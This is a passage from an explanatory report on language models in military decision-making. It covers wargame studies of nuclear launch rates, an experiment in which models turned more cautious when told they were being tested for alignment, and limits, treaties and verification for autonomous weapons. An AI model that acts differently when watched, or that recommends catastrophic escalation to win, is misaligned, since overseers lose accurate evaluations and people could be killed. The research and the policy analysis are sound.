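| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Opus's decision to launch depended on whether it was losing. Haiku launched less often when it was losing than when the sides were even. GPT-5.2 always launched, even when Alpha was about to win, so the prospect of defeat can't explain its choice. The four models not in the table launched at least 79% of the time in every position.

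### The same model in a different test

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, got a very different result with GPT-5.2 and seven other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model advised. Each model answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 answers in total.

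In the benchmark's escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. GPT-5.2 had taken action at least as forceful as nuclear use in all eight of Payne's deadline games, and it launched every time in Touchent's English test. Its rate was probably lower on the benchmark because the benchmark asked for a single recommendation in a crisis and did not tell the model to win, not because the model had become safer.

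The benchmark results are still worrying. Depending on the model, between 8% and 22% of the answers recommended a nuclear threat, which could make such threats seem routine to officials who read many of them. The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could therefore get very different advice.

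Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, so consistency does not guarantee caution.

### How much one sentence can change

In Touchent's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when it was winning and the prompt was in English, but never when the prompt was in Japanese. To find out why, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral duty and civilian lives, which the prompt did not. Most of the other models showed little or no such effect.

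The instruction to analyse the problem in English alone also raised Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to 93%. An official might add such an instruction just to get a more careful answer.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) found a similar sensitivity in 20 models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Their average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when the prompt began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". All 20 models became less willing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

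The extra sentence also changed what influenced the ratings. The chance of winning mattered most for 17 of the 20 models without it, but civilian casualties mattered most for 12 with it, mainly because the chance of winning counted for less. An armed force that tells a model that its values are being tested may therefore measure more caution than officers will see later, though this doesn't prove that the models were hiding anything.

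The country a model advises also affects its recommendations. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy. Sentences that stressed a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike had a smaller effect, increasing the share by at most about eight percentage points.

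### Were the models just playing a game?

In Touchent's test, a model could launch an imaginary missile to win a contest over "oranium", an invented resource. A model that did so may have correctly understood that nobody would die, so the launch doesn't necessarily show disregard for human life. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Anyone who quotes the launch rates should also mention those refusals.

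A simulation's level of abstraction may itself affect how models behave. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) draws on earlier wargaming research to argue that a realistic simulation calls for more moral judgment than an abstract one. Touchent's prompt never mentioned civilians, and the rules set no penalty for a launch.

Menus can also push models towards extreme actions. If five of 30 options involve nuclear strikes, such strikes can look like a normal part of the game. Jensen and colleagues checked their menu by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. Across all the nuclear topics in the sample, models proposed an alternative in 40 answers. At least one of two expert reviewers matched 28 of these to the option that the model had most often chosen before. The alternatives mostly combined the listed options or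 attached conditions to them. The menu in that study therefore hid some nuance but probably didn't create the main results.

The objection has limits, because real military planning can look like these experiments. Staff officers write several courses of action for a commander to compare, and may describe casualties in a few dry words. A model that treats an exercise as a game might treat a similarly worded real request the same way, and may be unable to tell the two apart.

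### Human players escalate too

Payne calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards. But real leaders have faced consequences that players in a game don't, so it would be fairer to compare the models with people playing the same game. Payne's tournament, Touchent's test and the benchmark had no human players.

Human players can escalate, as they did in RAND's wargame about a conflict in East Asia. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared human players with models more directly. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1, the same briefings and menus as groups of students at American universities had used in four simulations. The topics included Taiwan, the Middle East and the Arctic, and three of the simulations had two rounds.

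Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. Gemini and Claude shifted the most, and the students were in the middle. The models picked the same action as the students in 25–54% of first-round decisions but only 16–33% of second-round decisions. Rising severity is therefore not unique to AI, but a model that resembles human players at the start of a crisis may stop resembling them as it continues. Students are a weak substitute for ministers, and the study compared choices without establishing which were wise.

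### Simple changes that reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter tested whether ordinary users could make a model less aggressive. They reused Rivera's game, starting in peacetime, and had a small model, Mistral-7B, play all eight countries. They chose this model as a hard test because its developer had done less to prevent harmful answers than the developers of larger models. They ran ten games for each change they tested.

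One change adjusted the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. The others added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
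| Ask the model to weigh its aims against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Asking the model to think about de-escalation worked best. It reduced violent escalation by more than 80% and eliminated nuclear attacks, although the ten original games had only about six. The countries still escalated somewhat over the 14 days. On the last day the average score was 6.5, compared with 11.1 without the change.

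Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but an experiment with one small model in one scenario can't justify that conclusion. It also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 lost to every rival when it was restrained, so an enemy who expects de-escalation could exploit an adviser that always recommends it.

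A low temperature makes a model more predictable, which helps if its most likely answer is cautious. GPT-5.2 launched in all 90 of Touchent's English runs, so a lower temperature would hardly have changed the result. Instructions can also backfire. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when Lamparth and colleagues included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. The first priority was to protect American lives, which may have had more influence.

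Still, these changes take almost no effort, and a headquarters that uses a language model has little reason not to try them. It would have to test them on its own system and make sure that staff can't quietly remove them. An officer under pressure to win can also add a sentence that has the opposite effect.

### What better experiments would look like

Researchers could run each of Payne's seven scenarios with and without a deadline, keeping the wording otherwise the same, to separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. They could also change the rules so that a negotiated settlement has some value and no amount of territory can make up for a nuclear war. If models still refused every concession, it would be much harder to attribute the refusals to the rules.

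Detecting rare choices requires many repetitions. If a model would use nuclear weapons in 1% of crises, there is about a 90% chance that it would not use them in any of ten games. It would take about 300 games to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Jensen and colleagues also recommend shuffling the order of the options, varying the country and collecting experts' answers to the same questions.

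*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a simulated dispute over Greenland and compared their actions with records of how governments behaved in real territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. This comparison can show whether a model escalates where governments usually didn't, but not what the model ought to do.

The most useful missing experiment would have officers handle a simulated crisis, some with advice from a language model, some with advice from a human and some with no advice. Researchers would compare the officers' decisions rather than the model's. If officers ignored most of the reckless advice, a model's launch rate would matter less. But if they followed it when they were losing or short of time, even a model that was rarely aggressive could be dangerous. The experiment should use the system an armed force intends to buy, with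 its own instructions and documents, because these may make it behave differently from the public version.

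## Which limits could hold in combat

Officers who are losing, short of time or cut off from headquarters have reasons to drop a limit on their weapons, whether a person or a language model is advising them. Four questions help to judge whether the limit would survive:

- Who can switch it off, and how fast?
- What does it cost in combat?
- Can the enemy see that it is in force?
- Does it still work when communications fail?

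There are no public combat data on how often such limits hold, so the conclusions here about weapons are based mostly on how the weapons work, and those about agreements between rivals are based on earlier agreements about ships and nuclear missiles.

### Limits built into the weapon

| Limit | Who can lift it, and how fast | Main cost in combat | Can the enemy see it? | Works without a link? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
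| Area | The crew, in minutes before launch | Targets just outside the area escape | Only by watching many attacks | Yes, if the weapon knows its position |
| Time | The crew, but not beyond the life of the battery | Targets that appear late escape | Roughly, from a captured drone's battery | Yes |
| Target type | The crew or a programmer, in minutes to days | Disguised or unusual targets escape | Partly, from captured software | Yes, if recognition works |
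| Cap on shots | The crew, in seconds, unless ammunition sets the cap | Extra attackers get through | No | Yes for one weapon, not for a swarm that shares a cap |
| Abort when the link is lost | The crew or a programmer, in minutes | Jamming can stop every attack | Yes, by jamming | Yes |
| Break off or ask when out of bounds | The commander, by widening the bounds | Some good attacks end early | No | Yes, by breaking off |

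A limit on area works only if the weapon can determine its position. When jamming blocks satellite navigation, a drone can estimate its position from its speed and heading. If the estimate drifts by 2% of the distance flown, the drone may be 800 metres from its estimated position after 40 kilometres. A commander who wants to protect a village must then draw the boundary at least 800 metres short of it, and the enemy can park its vehicles in that strip. Matching camera pictures to stored images of the ground, as the V2U reportedly does, would allow a narrower margin.

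Time limits are more likely to hold because battery capacity sets them, and lifting them requires building a different weapon. No order or software update will keep a drone with 30 minutes of power in the air for a day. Similarly, a drone that destroys itself in its attack can attack only once.

A cap is harder to apply to a swarm. If 100 drones share a cap of 20 attacks, each drone needs a count of the others' attacks. If jamming splits the swarm in two, each half could make 20. The crew can prevent this by giving each half its own allowance of ten before launch, although one half may then run out while the other still has some left. A hard cap is dangerous for defensive guns, because an attacker who learns that the cap is 20 can send 21 missiles. Having the gun alert its crew at 20 and keep firing at anything about to hit would be safer.

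The default to abort is the only limit in the table that an enemy can easily test, by switching on a jammer and watching whether the drones turn away. If they do, the enemy knows that the limit is in force and how to stop the next attack. Commanders therefore have a strong reason to drop the limit, and both armies in Ukraine already use drones that carry on without a link once a pilot has chosen the target. A force could still keep the default for drones sent over towns, where a wrong attack does the most harm.

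As the Congressional Research Service describes the American requirement, a weapon must finish its attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, or else break off or ask for operator input. The requirement restricts the commander less, since an intention as broad as "anywhere within 50 kilometres in the next six hours" would hardly limit the weapon. It also depends on the weapon detecting that it is out of bounds, so it would not stop a drone that mistakes a bus for a tank. The requirement still applies when the senior review is waived, but Directive 3000.09, which contains it, does not cover cyberspace capabilities, where automated exchanges could be fastest.

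### A battery that may fire freely at missiles

Limits can also depend on the target. Imagine an air-defence battery guarding a port. Its software may fire at missiles by itself but needs approval to fire at crewed aircraft. Its radar tracks 30 objects that will arrive within a minute: 20 ballistic missiles, eight cruise missiles and two friendly jets returning home. Two operators need ten seconds for each review, so they can review 12 objects in that minute. If every shot needed approval, nobody would review the other 18.

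Under the limit, the software labels each object, and the operators see only those it labels as aircraft. If it makes no mistakes, they review only the two jets, which takes ten seconds. But in 2003 the Patriot's computer mistook a Tornado jet for a missile, and a battery with this limit would have fired at it without human approval. If the software mistakes a jet for a missile 5% of the time, there is almost a 10% chance that it fires at one or both of the jets, and the operators can't stop it.

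A better rule would let the battery fire freely only at objects doing something that no crewed aircraft can do, such as falling at 1,500 metres per second. It would need an operator's approval to fire at anything else. The ballistic missiles easily meet this test. Cruise missiles fly at about the speed of a jet, so the operators would have ten objects to review, which takes 50 of their 60 seconds. With 20 cruise missiles they would fall behind. The air force could help by keeping its own aircraft out of a marked corridor in which the battery may fire at anything.

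The crew could still switch the battery to fully automatic within seconds, so the armed force might require a second officer's consent and record each switch. The crew sits near the battery and doesn't need a long radio link to approve a shot, but may need one to find out whose aircraft they would be shooting at. If the crew doesn't answer, the battery should not fire at anything that might have people aboard.

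The enemy can't see this limit, but that matters less than it does for most limits, because the rule protects the defender's own pilots, and airliners, whether or not the enemy has a similar rule. In the earlier game of keeping or removing the human check, this is the case in which accidents harm a side so much that it does better to keep the check whatever its rival does.

### Hotlines and rules for incidents

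Other limits depend on the rival's cooperation. The simplest is a hotline, which puts a military at almost no disadvantage in combat but helps only if someone uses it. India and Pakistan already had a military hotline when a stray Indian missile landed in Pakistan in 2022, yet India took two days to explain what had happened. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

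Rules for incidents need less goodwill during a crisis because both sides agree on them beforehand. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea, after their warships and aircraft had followed and threatened each other and sometimes collided. Both navies promised to keep well clear of each other's ships, to signal their manoeuvres, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers. Naval officers met every year to discuss incidents.

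The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet. A captain could see whether the other ship was pointing its guns at him. But the agreement couldn't stop deliberate confrontations. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow objected to their route.

A version for uncrewed craft could require them to broadcast that they have no crew, stay a set distance from crewed ships and avoid aiming weapons at them. Programmers could write the distance into the software, so it would still apply if a craft lost its communications link. Each government could also name an office to answer questions about stray drones. Such rules do well on all the questions except the first, since either side can abandon them at once. They suit patrols and crises, but neither side will want its drones to broadcast their presence once fighting starts.

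Fujimoto and Benz explain that confidence-building measures of this kind reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed cuts or limits. One broad example is the political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy that the United States issued in November 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service, 58 states had endorsed it a year later. Russia and China were not among them, so the declaration doesn't cover the American military's main rivals.

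### An agreed pause on the battlefield

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has proposed a more ambitious limit, modelled on the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges. Governments would agree on a measure of escalation, based for example on the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. A treaty would require every military AI system to have a mechanism that pauses or scales back attacks when the measure rises too fast. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

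The proposal's main difficulty is that each side would calculate the measure from its own sensors. Suppose the threshold is 30 attacks in ten minutes. Side A counts 40 and pauses. Side B recognises 12 of them as decoys, counts 28 and carries on. A commander on side A who has just watched the enemy keep firing through a pause is unlikely to allow a second one.

The Center acknowledges that a pause might help an aggressor. An attacker could seize an island with few enough shots to stay below the threshold, and the pause would then stop the defender from taking it back. The Center would let defenders respond in proportion and would accept some tactical defeats to prevent a larger war, but a defender about to lose the island may not accept that trade. The Center also cites the international ban on chemical weapons as a precedent. Inspectors can sample chemicals and watch them being destroyed,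 however, while an army can remove a pause from its software overnight.

A narrower pause is more likely to hold. Two governments could agree that after a first clash between uncrewed craft, both sides will withdraw their craft ten kilometres for an hour. Both governments can observe the withdrawal without having to calculate anything.

### What the United States and China have said

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Such a channel would be most useful if the people on it could find out within minutes whether a weapon had malfunctioned. A diplomat would probably need access to military records to do that.

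Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) gives two differing public accounts of what Presidents Trump and Xi agreed when they met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said the two sides had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, both countries should keep AI "always under human control", a promise about AI in general.

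Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Even if both leaders did agree, "involved" is a weak requirement, because a commander meets it by choosing a search area and launching a swarm into it.

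That same week, American diplomats told a UN conference in Geneva that the presidents had discussed human control of autonomous weapons. The diplomats were still reluctant to accept a binding treaty, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays reporting by the Guardian. An officer can't look up what an unwritten understanding between leaders requires, and the next government may not consider itself bound by it, so it can't replace a treaty.

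The United States and China have been clearer about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use them, and both governments published this. The promise is easy to keep in combat for a country with nuclear-armed submarines at sea, because it can wait for its leaders to decide. It is harder to keep for a government that fears losing its leaders and launchers in the first hour, since waiting for a person might mean never retaliating. An enemy can't verify from outside that the promise is being kept, and the promise doesn't stop software from supplying the warning on which the person decides.

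### What the UN experts kept and cut

The expert group in Geneva came closer to putting built-in limits into an international text. In a statement to the group on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged delegates to keep the draft's limits, including bounds on area and time and a rule that only a human could change the weapon's targets and mission.

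The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, then presented the report to diplomats preparing the November conference. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the report requires control and human judgment to ensure that attacks comply with the law, and requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

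Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the text under discussion. The text also no longer covers design and development, and it refers only to the laws of war instead of all international law. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day. It also reports that a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI was dropped.

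France told the United Nations meeting that the missing elements included limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters, legal reviews of modified weapons, and technical standards for tests. The first gap is serious because a weapon allowed to redraw its own search area could go beyond the limits people set before launch.

The remaining text is still open to interpretation. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said it does not read the references to control and human judgment as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

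### Three positions on new rules

The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. After the November conference, it said that "while an opportunity has been missed, the imperative to act remains", according to A News. It urged governments to follow a resolution that 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. An army could check its own compliance more easily with the ban on targeting people, since a weapon's target list makes it fairly clear whether its software does that. Judging whether a weapon is unpredictable depends on testing and on where the army uses it.

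The United States prefers to explain how the existing laws of war apply and to agree on measures that help armed forces follow them. In 2025 it objected that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term, not a legal requirement, and that governments understood it differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. By September 2026 its delegate was praising the group's paragraphs on control and human judgment as critical advances. He asked for a multi-year mandate, smaller groups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about each country's practice, according to the United Nations transcript. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the American government also argued that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce the danger to civilians.

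Russia holds that existing law already fully covers these weapons. Its delegate told the same September meeting that he saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or bans, and that the weapons had big advantages under the laws of war. He called human control important but said each state should decide its "specific forms and methods". Russia could therefore argue that the crew exercised control over the drone at Zaporizhzhia by choosing a petrol station before launch.

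### What the November conference agreed

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to review it, and finished early on 21 November. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and all 128 members must accept any decision.

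Many other countries took positions in between. Antena 3 reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey argued for a non-binding agreement, while Ukraine, China and Iran supported a new protocol or were open to one. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction from the first day but said the Americans had looked for wording everyone could accept.

Conference president Julien Thöni said the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected even to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument by consensus. It may also recommend the instrument's legal status, which could be that of a binding protocol, A News reports.

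The mandate therefore provides for work on a text until 2028, but doesn't guarantee that the group will finish one, that it will be binding, or that it will restore what the experts cut in September. Nor does the mandate restrict armed forces in the meantime. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners had wanted a single year of negotiations leading to a protocol.

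Singapore's delegate made the best argument for patience at the September meeting, saying that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building and using these weapons stayed out of it. Austria had argued earlier in the meeting that there was no time left to wait, and that another round of discussion would not settle what the group had failed to settle in its last week. Both points are sound, and they lead to different kinds of agreement. A treaty among willing states could set a standard and affect what their companies sell. In 2008, governments that had failed to agree on a ban on cluster munitions in this forum adopted one outside it, without the United States, Russia or China. But such a treaty wouldn't reassure a commander facing the drones of a country that never signed.

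### Why software is hard to inspect

Even a treaty that every major power signed would need a way to detect cheating. Nuclear inspectors can measure something physical. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors used a neutron detector to tell them apart without opening them. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so their neutron patterns differed.

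No such instrument exists for confirming that a drone waits for human approval. A drone that waits and one that doesn't may differ by only a few lines of code. Fujimoto and Benz add that methods for working out what a neural network does are not yet mature enough to give evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Reading the ordinary code around the network is easier, and it could show that the drone asks for approval before it attacks. But an inspector would also have to check every route by which the drone might skip that step.

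Governments also don't want to show one another their software. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said in September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. Its worry is legitimate because the code would help an enemy find a flaw to exploit across a whole fleet. The exchanges the United States proposes are voluntary and concern practice, so they could build some trust without establishing whether a particular weapon waits for approval.

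### Logs, spot checks and visible hardware

One way round the secrecy is to check attacks afterwards. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces keep tamper-proof records of human control. A system of this kind could work as follows:

1. The control station saves the target picture, the operator's identity and the time of approval for each attack.
2. Software calculates a hash of the record. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the record but does not reveal what is in it.
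3. The armed force sends the hash to a neutral body soon after the attack.
4. If another government disputes the attack, the force hands over the full record, and inspectors calculate the hash again.

If the two codes match, nobody has changed the record since the force deposited its hash. The record stays secret unless there is a dispute, and the force can deposit hashes late if jamming delays them. But a matching code can't show that the operator looked at the picture. A dishonest force could have software generate the approvals, or it could leave some attacks out. Inspectors who found traces of 120 attacks but only 100 hashes would know that something was wrong, but nobody could count the attacks on a front with thousands of drone attacks a day.

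Logs are still worth keeping for an armed force's own use, which doesn't require the enemy's consent. They would let commanders see how long operators spend on each approval, which the public record on Gaza and Iran doesn't show.

Spot checks of the weapons themselves don't prevent later software changes. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones and has secretly removed the human check from 50. Inspectors who examine 30 at random have about a 79% chance of finding at least one. That is good enough to deter many cheats, but the army could remove the check from all 1,000 drones with a software update after the inspectors left. Sealed chips that accept only approved software would make this harder, although an army in a hurry could replace the chips.

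Limits on hardware and location are easier to verify. Inspectors can confirm that a drone has a receiver for commands, that its battery lasts 30 minutes or that it carries only one explosive charge. The battery and explosive limits restrict the damage a drone can do if nobody approves its attack, but none of these features proves that a person does. Rivals could also agree to keep large drone fleets away from each other's borders and nuclear bases, and use satellites to look for launch sites. Small drones would be the hardest to find, as Ukraine showed when it smuggled them close to Russian airbases in trucks.
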